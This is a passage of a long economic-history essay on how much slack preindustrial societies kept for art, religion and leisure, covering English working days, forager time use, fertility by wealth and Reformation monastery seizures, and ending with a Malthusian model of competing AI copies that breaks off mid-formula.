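Nobody has a full account of how any preindustrial society divided its output, but we can make rough estimates. In the Roman Empire in 165, the army took about 4% of output and the rest of the central government about 2%. Temples, games, sculpture and poetry depended mainly on the elite, who received 23% of output. If rich families spent between a tenth and a third of their income on these, art and religion took between 2% and 8% of output and may have cost about as much as the army.

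Medieval Europe probably spent more on religion. The Church's income cannot have been much above a fifth of farm output, and large churches took about 1% of output in most places, so a total of roughly 5–15% for religion seems plausible. Most of it would have fed and housed priests, monks and nuns. Comparing this with spending on war is harder here, because lay lords held land in return for military service and used the same rents to pay for knights, feasts and chapels.

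These ranges could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they depend on how much of the elite's spending we count as art. A silver cup is partly a work of art and partly a store of wealth, and a castle chapel may have been only one room of a fortress.

### Art that left few traces

Surviving art exaggerates the elite's share of spending on art and religion, because stone lasts for centuries while songs are lost unless people keep singing them or write them down. If the roughly 98% of Romans outside the elite spent 3% of their income on worship, music and decoration, they spent about as much in total as the elite would have by spending a tenth of theirs. Hardly any of this non-elite spending would be visible today.

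Famous cathedrals are a small fraction of Italy's churches, so looking only at them misses most of the country's religious building. Salvo and Weisdorf use a catalogue of 57,022 Catholic buildings in Italy, of which only 290, or 0.5%, are cathedrals. The rest are mostly ordinary churches in towns and villages, about seven for every municipality. Many date from after 1800, and older buildings are less likely to have survived, so the catalogue does not show how many churches a medieval village had.

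James's work on the Paris region has a similar bias, because he studies about 840 of the more impressive churches and leaves out a similar number of plainer ones. Even so, Chartres cathedral accounts for less than 4% of the building costs he lists in *Units of construction*, from Creation of Gothic. It cost about 73 times as much as the small parish church at Cerseuil, which builders added to in perhaps twenty stages. A village that could not afford a church all at once could still build one over several generations.

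Ordinary people also helped to pay. According to Salvo and Weisdorf, Italian churches from the eleventh to the thirteenth century relied increasingly on merchants, craft guilds and confraternities (religious clubs for lay people). In York, craft guilds put on a cycle of Bible plays in the streets from the late fourteenth century until 1569, with their own members as actors. Guild members were poorer than landowners but were not the poorest people in the city.

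Old timber provides further evidence, because its rings show when the trees were cut down. *Regional Patterns of Late Medieval and Early Modern European Building Activity* finds that people felled far fewer trees for building when grain was expensive. If landowners had paid for most building, we might expect the opposite, because expensive grain made them richer. The pattern makes more sense if many of those paying for building had to buy their food, though landowners too may have put off building when it cost more to feed workers. The timber came from all kinds of buildings, so it is better evidence about houses and barns than about art.

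None of this evidence measures how much time or money a typical peasant spent on music or worship. Singing at work and praying at home took little of either, so people could have done both even with almost no surplus. Candles, feasts and gifts to the parish are harder to explain, because they used up food or money that could have gone to children.

### Whose slack it was

If a landowner spent a hundred sacks of rent on a chapel and still kept his land, those sacks were slack for him. They were not slack for the farmers, who had to pay them whatever he did with them. The masons had no slack while they carved either, because they were earning their living. Owen notes that building workers left for other sites the day their pay stopped.

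But villagers could use a chapel, unlike a lord's jewels. They married there, heard music and looked at the paintings, and many would probably have chosen to pay something towards it. We can't tell how much, because rent and tithes were compulsory.

Gifts to the Church are harder to classify. Owen describes Church fundraising as coercive because preachers asked for money while talking about Hell and offering indulgences, which promised less time in Purgatory. But most donors already believed in Purgatory. A widow who paid for prayers for her husband was buying something she wanted very much, even if the Church had taught her to want it. Her gift counts as slack if her family could spare the money without falling behind its neighbours, and as a real loss if her children went hungry.

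The slack of the rich depended on force as well as rent. Milanovic and colleagues point out that policing costs money and that people at subsistence may rebel, so elites could not safely take everything. Alfani and colleagues argue that heavy extraction may have helped weaken the Han dynasty, which lost power in the year 9, and that inequality made parts of China less able to withstand the famines and floods that followed. They have more direct evidence from Mexico, where the provinces that rebelled against the Aztecs and joined the Spaniards were those from which the empire had extracted the most. The richest 1% of Aztecs received 42% of the empire's income in about 1492, and by 1521 the empire had fallen, though smallpox and Spanish weapons also contributed greatly to its fall.

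## How much free time working people and foragers had

Wages and diets do not measure how much leisure people had, because a family with no surplus food could have had free time. Leisure is still a fair test of how much slack competition left, since families can usually use some of their free time to get more food, by weeding more carefully or working for a neighbour, and raise more children on that food. If competition removed whatever did not help people survive or reproduce, it should have removed idle time as well as feasts.

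In the Malthusian model, leisure works much like a luxury. Let h be the share of possible working days that people actually work. Income per person is then

y = A(L/H)^(1−γ) · h^γ

and population settles at

H = L(A·h^γ/ȳ)^(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, population is proportional to h, so if everyone works a tenth fewer days, the population ends up a tenth smaller, and each person has enough extra land to earn the same income in fewer days. With γ = 0.3, which fits the English estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, the population ends up only about 4% smaller.

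A household that rests while its neighbours work is worse off. If it lives on wages and works a tenth fewer days, it loses a tenth of its income, and its numbers fall behind its neighbours' as fast as those of a household that spends a tenth of its income on luxuries.

### Counting working days in England

Employers before 1800 seldom recorded how many days a labourer worked in a year, so historians have to infer it. Church calendars give an upper limit. A year has 313 days that are not Sundays. England abolished 49 holy days in 1536, during the Reformation, so someone who had kept them all before then could have worked at most about 264 days a year.

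*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) estimates how many days a year day labourers worked by comparing their pay with that of men who earned a yearly wage plus food and lodging. If men could move freely between the two kinds of work, both groups should have earned about the same in a year, so dividing yearly pay by the daily wage gives the number of days that day labourers worked. In the first decade of the 1400s, for example, yearly pay was worth about 391 pence, including food and lodging, and a day's work paid about 3.5 pence, which implies 112 days. Humphries and Weisdorf collected records of 6,800 yearly payments from the six centuries before 1850.

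In *Was there an 'Industrious Revolution' before the Industrial Revolution?*, Allen and Weisdorf calculate how many days a man had to work to buy his family a fixed basket of bread, beer, meat, cloth and fuel. This number equals the actual working year only if people stopped working once they had earned enough to buy the basket. To check this, they collected other historians' estimates of the actual working year, which appear in the last column of the table. The first two estimates come from a study of Somerset miners who also farmed, the third from estate and household accounts, and the rest from court records.

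| Decade | Days implied by yearly pay | Days needed to buy the basket | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1430s | 124 | about 150 | 165 |
| 1530s | 146 | about 180 | 180 |
| 1610s | 198 | 305 | 266 (1600–49) |
| 1750s | 246 | about 250 | 231 |
| 1810s | 319 | 391 | 343 (1800) |
| 1830s | 338 | 285 | 276 |

The methods disagree by as much as a hundred days in the 1610s, but they all show a short working year in the fifteenth century and a very long one by 1800. (No man can work 391 days a year. By then, families had to buy less or send more of their members out to work.)

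*The Longest Years* (Voth 2001) estimates working hours from court records in London and northern England, in which witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw a crime. After correcting for the times of day when few people reported crimes, Voth finds that 41.5% of witnesses were at work around 1760. For people awake 17 hours a day, that is about seven hours of work a day, Sundays included, or 2,576 hours a year. His figures for 1800 and 1830 are 3,328 and 3,356 hours.

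The increase in working hours is more certain than its size. Voth had 686 witnesses for 1760 but only 194 for 1830, and the increase between those dates could be from 138 to 1,422 hours. His estimates for farm workers rest on between 19 and 35 people in each period. Voth accepts that his sample may contain too many people who were working; a shopkeeper who catches a thief, for example, is usually at work. This would inflate the totals for all periods, but not necessarily change the difference between them.

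### Leisure or lack of work

After the Black Death, day labourers seem to have worked less as their wages rose. Humphries and Weisdorf's figures imply that they worked 161 days a year in the 1330s and 112 in the first decade of the 1400s. Meanwhile, the buying power of a day's pay roughly doubled, but yearly income rose by only about 44%. If labourers could choose how much to work, they took about half of the gain as goods and half as free time. This fits the prediction that people devote more to things they value after a windfall.

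The figure of 112 days may be somewhat too low. It depends on the value of a yearly worker's food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf estimate from the price of a standard basket. Where records from the 1390s to the 1450s give the actual value, it is about an eighth higher on average, which would add fewer than ten days. If day labourers also earned more per year than men with secure jobs, the working year just after the plague was more like 130 to 140 days. Clark and McComb's evidence on workers' meals also suggests a longer year. But in one set of accounts from 1361–62, employers paid a full year's salary for 21 weeks' work, or between 105 and 126 days.

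Historians disagree about whether men wanted to work so little. Christopher Dyer, whom both papers quote, thinks that workers between 1349 and 1520 aimed for a certain amount of money or goods and stopped when they had it. John Hatcher doubts that employers had 250 days of work to offer. He argues that 250 days' pay at late medieval wages would have made day labourers richer than many people with land of their own.

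The labour laws of the time support Dyer. After the plague, workers preferred to hire themselves out by the day, and lawmakers tried to force them into yearly contracts. Employers with too little work to offer would hardly have needed such laws. Lack of work is a more likely reason for the idle days before the plague, when wages were low and land was scarce.

But these men's families were not well off. In the early 1400s, a labourer's yearly income bought about 1.7 of the baskets of goods that Humphries and Weisdorf use. Each basket was enough for one adult, and a couple with three children needed about three and a half. To buy that many, he would have had to work about 225 days. A father who worked only 112 days must have valued his rest highly, had another source of income or failed to find more work.

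Many labourers also earned income by farming small plots of their own. Wage records omit this work, so a man who worked for wages on 112 days did not necessarily have the rest of the year free. The Somerset miners are better evidence of leisure, because their totals include farm work. In 1433, they spent 135 days farming and mined on only about 30 of the remaining 130 working days. By 1578, they were mining on about 125 of those 130 days. A quiet season on the farm cannot explain the roughly one hundred days left unused in 1433, but weak demand for ore might.

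London building workers show that a longer working year does not always mean hardship. Around 1750, according to Allen and Weisdorf, they could buy their families' basket with about 140 days' pay, but they worked more than 300 days. The historian Jan de Vries argues that households gave up leisure to buy new goods such as tea, sugar and clocks, and the builders may well have used their slack this way. Farm labourers, by contrast, seem to have worked longer mainly to keep buying the same basket.

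### Work outside the wage records

All these estimates of the working year are mainly or entirely about men. Humphries and Weisdorf find that even after the Black Death an unskilled man could hardly support more than one other person on his pay, so wives and children must have earned or grown much of what the family lived on. Humphries and Weisdorf's *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850* finds that unskilled women did not share in the "golden age" that followed the Black Death.

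Allen and Weisdorf estimate that around 1800, allowing for larger families, the basket of goods cost 425 days of a farm labourer's pay, while he worked about 343 days a year. Women and children therefore had to earn about 19% of the family's income. Household budgets from the time show almost the same share.

Cooking, brewing, spinning and looking after children also took a lot of time, and wage records leave out nearly all of it. Cows still had to be milked and babies fed on holy days, so a ban on ploughing probably freed more of men's time than women's.

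### The "original affluent society"

Hanson believes that farmers had less leisure than foragers, and many anthropologists have thought the same. In the 1960s, Richard Lee studied the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert. Marshall Sahlins drew on Lee's figures and others from northern Australia when he called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society" in 1966. He argued that they wanted little and could get it in a few hours, whereas anthropologists had usually described them as searching constantly for food. According to *original affluent society (Marshall Sahlins, 1966)* (2022), a summary of the debate, foragers in the studies he used did about fifteen to twenty hours of necessary work a week.

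Lee counted only the time people spent getting food. Adding food processing and cooking raises the total to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. Economist Writing Every Day's *The history of work and the myth of a leisurely past* (2021) points out that foragers also had to move camp. Walking 400 km a year with small children, at 3 km an hour, takes about 2.6 hours a week. Estimates that include such tasks range from 35 to 43 hours a week.

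*!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a new analysis of data from the 1960s, finds that the !Kung's nutrition and health were precarious at best. If they had free time, they may have had it without plentiful food. Perhaps more hunting would have brought in little extra food, or perhaps they were underfed and needed the rest.

### What time-use studies found

Comparing foragers in one place with farmers in another mixes the effects of farming with those of climate and custom. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues avoid much of this problem in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019) by studying a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. People in some Agta camps live almost entirely by foraging, while those in others do a lot of farm work. The researchers recorded what everyone in a camp was doing four times a day, for a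 total of 10,706 observations of 359 people in ten camps. The table shows how the 142 adults spent daylight hours.

| Activity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the camp | 41.1% | 17.3% |
| Chores | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Childcare | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| Leisure | 33.8% | 35.5% |

Men and women had about the same amount of leisure. Women did less than half as much work as men outside the camp, but more inside it.

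Adults had less leisure in camps that did less foraging. Farming and other non-foraging jobs made up between 0% and 80% of work outside the camp. Across that range, the share of daylight that adults spent at leisure fell by about 15 percentage points, or some twelve hours a week. Most of the difference was among women, and the effect for men was too small to distinguish from zero. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers worked, reported that foragers worked about 20 hours a week outside the camp and people who mainly farmed worked about 30.

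The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten camps. The Agta also differ from the first farmers in important ways. They mostly work in other people's rice fields, which yield far more than early farms did. Their foraging is also unusually productive, because they trade about half of their meat and fish for rice that has two and a half to three and a half times as many calories.

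Earlier studies found that the Agta camps that were more settled and did more farming had higher fertility, but also worse health and more child deaths. If the higher fertility outweighs the deaths, families in these camps have given up leisure and raised more children, as the competitive view predicts.

*Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich 2019) compares working hours in eight small societies in Africa, South America and Indonesia, using 45,019 observations of 863 adults. Its totals include housework, food preparation and childcare. Men who produced nothing for sale worked about 45 hours a week, and those who worked entirely for the market about 55. Women worked 53 to 55 hours either way. The Efe of central Africa, the closest of the eight to full-time foragers, worked the second-fewest hours. But even the least commercial people generally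 worked more than Sahlins claimed, as Bhui told MIT Sloan.

Much of the disagreement about foragers' free time comes from what counts as work. The average Agta adult spends about 24 hours a week working outside the camp. Chores and childcare bring the total to about 55 hours, as much as the women in the comparison by Bhui and colleagues.

Medieval English farmers did not clearly work more than foragers do. A man who worked 165 ten-hour days a year, as miners did in 1433, averaged about 32 hours a week, not counting chores. That is close to the hours of Agta who mainly farm. Voth estimates 64 hours a week for 1800. In England, at least, most of the loss of leisure seems to have come thousands of years after farming began.

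### Why free time could survive near subsistence

Farmers may have been unable to turn much of their free time into food. If a family can reap a third of an acre a day and must bring in its grain within thirty days, it can harvest only ten acres, however hard it works in January. This winter leisure is slack, because no neighbour can get ahead by giving it up. A labourer who finds no work in January also has this slack, though he would rather have the wages. But the slack lasts only until somebody finds a use for the time. Once merchants pay for spinning and weaving, a family that works through the winter can buy more food than one that rests.

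Even in the growing season, extra work on a small plot brings diminishing returns. With γ between 0.3 and 0.5, a family that works 10% less on its own land loses only about 3% to 5% of its output. If δ is 0.01, its descendants would take between 1,300 and 2,200 years to halve in number relative to those of harder-working neighbours, compared with 660 years for a family that gave up a tenth of its income. Competition would therefore remove leisure more slowly than it removed spending, and most of this free time was slack over any period a farmer could care about.

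Work also uses up food. If a day of weeding burns 1,000 more calories than a day of rest and adds 1,200 to the harvest, the family gains only 200 calories, and on poorer soil it would lose some. English wage earners were far from the point where extra work burned as much food as it earned, since even the low daily wage of 1650 bought over 10,000 calories of wheat. People on small or exhausted plots may have been close to it.

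Agta men do not work more in farming camps, and Dyble and colleagues suggest this may be because they have no more rest than they need. Rest that keeps a person fit for work is not slack, any more than an em's productive breaks are. But people can enjoy each other's company while they recover, and the Agta spent 72% of their leisure close to at least one other adult.

Holidays gave people slack within a village because religious rules bound all the competitors. If people would otherwise have worked on all 49 holy days that England abolished, observing them cut the working year by about 16%. In the model, this makes the population 7% to 16% smaller than that of a rival society without holy days.

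In the 1430s, men probably lost little income to the holy days. On the estimates above, they worked at least a hundred days fewer than the calendar allowed, so they could usually make up the time, except during the harvest. By the 1610s, a farm labourer needed 305 days' pay to buy his family's basket, but under the old calendar he could have worked only about 264 days. Allen and Weisdorf suggest that the abolition may have been meant to help the poor keep up their consumption by letting them work more. Other countries later removed holy days too, the Netherlands in 1574, France in 1666 and Austria in 1754.

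## Whether spending on valued ends lasted or was competed away

Estimates of elite income or church building at a single date cannot show whether slack was stable or competition was slowly removing it. To find out, we have to follow families, institutions and whole societies over centuries.

### Rich families had more children

English wills suggest that the families who enjoyed the most luxury also had the most surviving children. If luxury had left them with fewer descendants, thriftier families might have replaced them. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, found that among men who made wills between 1585 and 1638, the richest left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. In *Malthus and Darwin*, another draft chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark reports that men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men who left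 £1,000 or more had over four.

The rich had too many children for all of them to stay rich. In Suffolk between 1620 and 1638, men who left more than £500 made up 7.9% of their generation, but their sons made up 13.1% of the next. Wealth per person hardly changed, so many of these sons must have ended up poorer than their fathers. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and craftsmen's sons became labourers.

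In *Malthus to Modernity*, Clark and Cummins extend the analysis to 14,865 wills. Among men who married between 1500 and 1779, the richest tenth had 4.2 surviving children and the poorest tenth had 2.4. Most of the gap came from births, since the children of the rich were only slightly more likely to survive. Rich men's wives did not marry much younger, but they had children closer together and continued having them to a later age.

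We can use these figures to estimate how many descendants a luxury cost. Property brought the poorest third of will-makers 0.17 of an average yearly wage and the richest third 5.02. Suppose that everyone also earned one average wage by working. The richest third then had 6.02/1.17, or about 5.1, times the income of the poorest third, but only 3.86/2.54, or about 1.5, times as many surviving children. A 1% higher income therefore went with

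ln(1.52)/ln(5.15) ≈ 0.26%

more children. Over a generation of thirty years, this corresponds to a δ of about 0.0085 a year. That is close to Bouscasse and colleagues' higher estimate of 0.009, which did not rely on wills.

On this estimate, a man in the richest third who spent half his income on musicians and silver would have had about 3.2 surviving children instead of 3.9, which is still more than the 2.5 of the poorest third. His descendants would have been outnumbered over time by those of equally rich but thriftier men, though not by those of the poor. As the sons of the rich moved down in society, they could even have spread expensive tastes among farmers and craftsmen.

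Clark argues that the children of the rich spread the patience, hard work and thrift that had made their parents rich, and that these habits gradually became dominant in English society and prepared it for the Industrial Revolution. The wills do show that rich men kept their money in the family, since gifts to the poor were typically less than 0.5% of what they left. But wills do not record what a man spent on music, clothes or the parish church while he was alive.

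### Criticisms of Clark's argument

McCloskey (2008), in *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'*, objects that Clark never calculates how far the higher birth rates of the rich could have spread their values. She also doubts that the rich had the values he describes. A wealthy Londoner in 1400 spent most of his effort on protecting his monopoly of the wool trade, and his sons may have learned to do the same. If sober business habits made people rich, other families would have copied them, for example from the many handbooks for young businessmen.

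Copying can also preserve a habit that leaves families with fewer surviving children. On the estimate above, families that spend a tenth of their income on music have 2.7% fewer in each generation. If all children took after their parents, musical families would become ever rarer. But if one child in ten ignores the parents' example and has an even chance of taking up music, the share of musical families settles at about 43%, where newcomers to music replace the families that selection removes. So even a little imitation can keep such a habit common indefinitely, as long as outsiders find it attractive.

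De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, dispute the claim that the rich had more descendants. They argue that earlier studies took too little account of people who never married or whose marriages were childless. The average number of surviving children in a social class is

n = m(1−z)b(1−d)

where m is the share who marry, z the share of marriages without children, b the number of births in the other marriages and d the share of children who die young. Suppose that gentry couples with children raise four each and labouring couples three. If 80% of the gentry marry and 24% of their marriages are childless, the average is 0.80 × 0.76 × 4, or 2.4. If 90% of labourers marry and 10% of their marriages are childless, their average is also 2.4.

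These numbers are only an illustration, though an earlier study found that 24% of British nobles who married had no children. De la Croix and colleagues find from parish registers that gentry, merchants and professionals reproduced no faster than the lower classes. Farmers and traders, who ranked between these groups, had the most surviving children.

Clark and Cummins' wills, however, include single and childless men, and show that the rich were less likely than the poor to die unmarried. The two studies may disagree because one ranks people by wealth, using wills, and the other by occupation, using parish registers. A register would put a carpenter who employed ten men in the same group as one who owned nothing. But many poor men left no will, and those who did may not have been typical of the poor.

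The highest aristocrats had no reproductive advantage for most of the period. According to Clark, English kings, queens, dukes and duchesses barely replaced themselves between 1480 and 1679, and over the next fifty years each generation was a fifth smaller than the last. War is a more likely cause than luxury. Before 1480, 26% of deaths among men in this group were violent. After 1730 that share had fallen to 3%, and each generation was 50% larger than the one before, although dukes still lived in luxury.

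### How estates and monasteries kept their land

Landowners with several sons risked seeing their estates divided into small shares. Clark estimates that in the century before the Black Death, men who held land directly from the English crown left about 1.8 surviving sons each. If every father had divided his estate equally among his sons, each great-grandson would have received about a sixth of it. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited the land, so the estate and its rent stayed whole. His brothers had to marry heiresses, learn a trade, fight or enter the Church. The family could keep spending on building and entertaining because most of its descendants had no share in the estate.

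A monastery produced no heirs, so it relied on recruits from other families. A house of sixty monks who each served for thirty years needed only two recruits a year. Some were younger sons without land who might never have married anyway, so their parents lost few grandchildren by giving them to the Church.

A monastery kept its fields when its monks died. It paid no dowries, did not divide its land among heirs and seldom sold any, so gifts accumulated. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, cite estimates that just before the Reformation the Church controlled about a third of the farmland in Württemberg, in south-western Germany, and about a quarter in Ruppin, near Berlin. Neighbouring families could not inherit these fields, however many children they had. Monasteries therefore had considerable slack in any competition between families, but they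 depended on rulers who could take their land by force.

### What happened when rulers took the monasteries

Cantoni and colleagues collected the opening and closing dates of 3,094 monasteries in the German lands. The number near the average town was steady from 1475 until 1517, when Martin Luther published his attack on the sale of indulgences. Many monasteries closed within the next few decades. The table compares territories and universities that became Protestant with those that stayed Catholic.

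| Measure | Protestant | Catholic |
|---|---|---|
| Monasteries near the average town, 1517 to 1600 | Fell by more than two-thirds | Fell much less |
| Theology's share of degrees | From about 10% to under 2% | Fell, then recovered by 1600 |
| New buildings in the late 1500s | Nearly two secular for each church | About one secular for each church |

Graduates' careers changed too. Before the Reformation, about 57% of graduates took their first job in the Church. This share then fell by about 12 percentage points more at Protestant universities than at Catholic ones. More graduates of Protestant universities seem to have gone into administration, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

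Cantoni and colleagues used records from over 2,000 towns to study building. They find that Protestant territories started about 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than Catholic ones between 1550 and 1599, after allowing for how much each territory had built before. This is a large difference, since the average before the Reformation was 2.2. About half of the extra buildings were palaces or administrative buildings. The evidence that Protestants built fewer churches than Catholics is weaker, and the difference could be due to chance after allowing for earlier construction.

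Rulers took much of the monasteries' wealth for themselves in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories the paper examines. In Hesse, the ruler received 40% of it. The count of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer residence and another into a home for his brother. Some of the money went to schools, poor relief and pensions for former monks.

Rivalry between states might have forced rulers to spend this wealth on war, but Cantoni and colleagues find no shift towards military building before 1600. However, their records do not include soldiers' pay, and the ruler of Brandenburg used church treasure to pay state debts. Monastic wealth more clearly paid for war in England. Domesday Book had recorded monks among the country's great landowners some 450 years before Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540. In the 1540s he sold much of their land to pay for wars with France and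 Scotland.

Cantoni and colleagues attribute the German seizures to a change in the bargain between rulers and the Church. Rulers had allowed the Church land, tax exemptions and some political power, and in return the Church taught their subjects that they ruled with God's approval. Monasteries also supplied most of the baggage carts for lords' armies. Luther's followers offered rulers similar religious approval in return for fewer concessions. On this account, allowing the Church part of its wealth had been useful spending for rulers. They cut it when a substitute required fewer resources, just as a chief who held feasts only to deter raiders would cut the feasts if he found a less demanding way to deter them.

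The bargain also changed in Catholic territories, where areas near a Protestant border built secular buildings at almost the Protestant rate. Between 1550 and 1599, Protestant territories started about 1.25 more secular buildings per decade than Catholic areas far from any Protestant border, but only 0.13 more than Catholic areas near one. This is some of the best evidence that rivalry can spread a cut in religious spending. Every kingdom in western Europe had supported the same Church for centuries, so none had been at a disadvantage to the others for doing so. Once some rulers stopped, the Church had less bargaining power in neighbouring territories.

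### When poorer peoples conquered richer ones

Song China (960–1279) is Wu's main example of a society that was too comfortable to survive. He cites an estimate that its income per person in the eleventh century was more than three times what Maddison assumed for most ancient societies. Commerce and manufacturing provided two-thirds of its taxes.

The Khitans, originally nomads, lived north of the Song. They fought the Song for 25 years, then accepted a yearly tribute from them. During the more than 120 years of peace that followed, the Khitans developed their own manufacturing. The Jurchens, a poorer people, then conquered them. Two years later, the Jurchens took the Song capital and the northern half of China. They too became more settled, and the Mongols conquered them about a century later.

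This sequence fits the idea that comfort makes a people easy to conquer, but the Song outlasted both the Khitans and the Jurchens. After defeating the Jurchens, the Mongols needed another 45 years to take southern China. Wu's own theory, in which food producers overrun others by multiplying, fits the sequence badly, because China had over two hundred times as many people as Mongolia. The nomads' main advantage may have been their horses. Levine and Modica mention the historian Philip Hoffman's similar suggestion that Central Asians could repeatedly invade India partly because their land was better for raising horses.

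Wu's better example is Qin, one of seven kingdoms competing for control of China before 221 BC. Its minister Shang Yang punished commerce, restricted entertainment and rewarded farming. Qin's people were poor, but its army defeated all six rivals. Yet rebels overthrew the Qin dynasty fifteen years after its victory. The Han dynasty that followed, whose elite received about half of the surplus, ruled for some four centuries with one interruption.

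Conquest could destroy luxuries. According to Wu, after the western Roman Empire fell, even the elite struggled to afford the tiled roofs that the poorest Roman peasants had once had. He mainly blames the invaders, though he grants that civil wars and epidemics had probably weakened the economy. But Rome had conquered many poorer peoples, and by Levine and Modica's count it dominated the Mediterranean for 422 years while it paid for baths, games and temples. Wu also points out that Europeans later took over much of America, Africa and India, where people were poorer.

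Giving up art would often have made little difference to an army. In 1294–95, Edward I of England raised the largest army of his reign, at most 31,000 men, or about 0.6% of the population. On Johnson's estimate, England's large churches employed at most 1,315 labourers a year. If all of them had joined the army, it would have been about 4% larger. Even if the king had spent their whole year's wages on extra soldiers for a four-month campaign, the army would have grown by only about 13%, far too little to match an enemy with twice as many men.

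### Whether there was enough time to tell

Slower erosion takes longer to detect. The table uses the δ of 0.0085 from the English wills to show how numerous households with a costly practice would be, relative to neighbours without it, if children always took after their parents and the practice brought no benefit.

| Share of income the practice costs | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 5,000 years |
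|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 65% |
| 2% | 84% | 42% |
| 5% | 65% | 11% |
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 5% | Almost none |

Nobody could detect a decline of 8% over a thousand years from medieval records. So the survival of great churches, which cost about 1% of output in most places, is compatible with either stable slack or slow erosion. Religion as a whole cost perhaps 5–15% of output, and a decline in that share should have been visible over the Middle Ages. But tithes and rents were compulsory, so a less devout family could not easily get ahead by refusing to pay. The table is more informative about voluntary habits, such as paying for musicians, but we have no records of those that cover a thousand years.

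Contests between states provide even less evidence, because there were so few. Levine and Modica count only two breakdowns of central rule in Egypt in 1,617 years and two in Persia in 1,201. In the ten-province example, a temple budget of 5% of a state's power shifted its odds of ruling everything only to about 1 to 1.26. A historian would need the results of roughly 300 independent contests to distinguish such odds from even ones.

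The German evidence is detailed enough to reveal a gradual decline in religious spending, but it shows little. Before 1517, the number of monasteries was steady, and neither degrees nor building was shifting away from religion, though graduates had already begun to choose secular careers more often. Religious spending then fell sharply within two generations, which is too fast for competition between families to have caused it. The monasteries had stable slack as long as rulers protected them, and lost it when rulers could gain more by ending that protection. Much of what the monasteries lost became slack for princes, who spent it on palaces.

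So spending on valued ends lasted, though particular kinds of it did not always, and the people who controlled it changed. Some of it was useful to those who paid for it, as the Church was to rulers. The rest may have been slowly eroding, but if so, it had not disappeared by the late eighteenth century, when wealth stopped bringing a reproductive advantage. Clark and Cummins find that English couples who married after 1780 had about 3.2 surviving children at every level of wealth. A family that spent less on luxuries and kept more of its wealth could therefore no longer expect to leave more descendants.

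## Whether the historical evidence carries over to populations of AI systems

Even if competition between English families eased after 1780, it could return more strongly among AI systems, because anyone who can pay for more hardware can run more copies. Before 1800, people had slack partly because population grew slowly, landowners kept their rents, and every worker had human needs. Rules, walls and distance also held rivals back. AI systems might have none of these protections.

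No AI population is under Malthusian competition yet, because people decide how many copies to run and keep whatever the copies earn. Most arguments about a future with such competition assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work.

### How fast copying would use up a windfall

In the Malthusian model, the strength of farmers' demographic response, δ, was about 0.01 a year. Suppose it is 10 a year for AI systems, so that copies double in number every five weeks when each earns twice what it costs to run. (The running cost, mostly hardware and electricity, takes the place of subsistence income.) With γ at 0.5, the half-life of a windfall is

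ln 2 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.139 years

or about 51 days, compared with 139 years for farmers. A habit that takes a tenth of income halves the relative numbers of those who have it in eight months instead of 660 years.

Yet income need not settle any closer to subsistence. The steady gap is gA/((1−γ)δ), so if productivity grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the gap is 0.5/5, or about 10%. Farmers had the same gap when productivity grew by 0.05% a year, because growth and the response to it were both a thousand times slower. An AI system that also thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience the 51 days as 139 years, but people would still have only 51 days to react.

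Farmers had a nearly fixed supply of land, whereas factories keep making chips. The research institute Epoch AI tracks this growth, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Let L now stand for hardware, growing at a rate gL. The gap between income and subsistence, g, then changes by

dg/dt = gA + (1−γ)gL − (1−γ)δg

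and settles at

ln(y/ȳ) = gA/((1−γ)δ) + gL/δ

Tripling every year means gL is ln 3, or about 1.1. With δ at 10, this adds 0.11 to the gap, and income settles about 23% above subsistence while the number of copies grows eightfold a year. The table varies the speed of copying and keeps productivity growth at 50% a year.

| Time for copies to double when income is twice subsistence | Half-life of a windfall | Steady income relative to subsistence, fixed hardware | The same, hardware tripling every year |
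|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 months | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 5 weeks | 51 days | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 1 week | 10 days | 1.02 | 1.04 |

So even very rapid growth leaves AI copies near subsistence if they multiply within weeks. The results also depend on γ, whose value nobody knows for an AI economy. If scarce inputs mattered much less than farmland did, so that 1−γ was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the half-life in the middle row would be about eight months.

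Growth in hardware makes copies richer, but it does not protect those that spend income on things they value. Suppose that δ is 10, hardware triples every year, and a few copies spend a tenth of their income on music while the rest spend nothing on it. The copies that spend on music nearly triple in number each year, while the others multiply eightfold. After five years, the music spenders' share of the population has fallen to about 1/200 of its initial level. If hardware then stops growing, the number of music spenders falls by about 65% a year.

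Growth has to stop eventually. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once growth stopped, AI copies would lose half their gains in 51 days.

Restricting copying would keep incomes up, as late marriage did in England, but a mild custom would do little. With δ at 0.01, five fewer births per thousand people each year raise farmers' subsistence income by 65%. To raise copies' subsistence income as much with δ at 10, a rule would have to stop them from multiplying about 150-fold a year. But a government might find data centres easier to police than marriages. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing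 power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Who would earn wages and who would own the land

Barnett's main argument is about human wages. He adds capital, such as factories and railways, to a model in which land is scarce. In the notation used here for farmers, with L again standing for land, output is

Y = A·H^a·K^b·L^c

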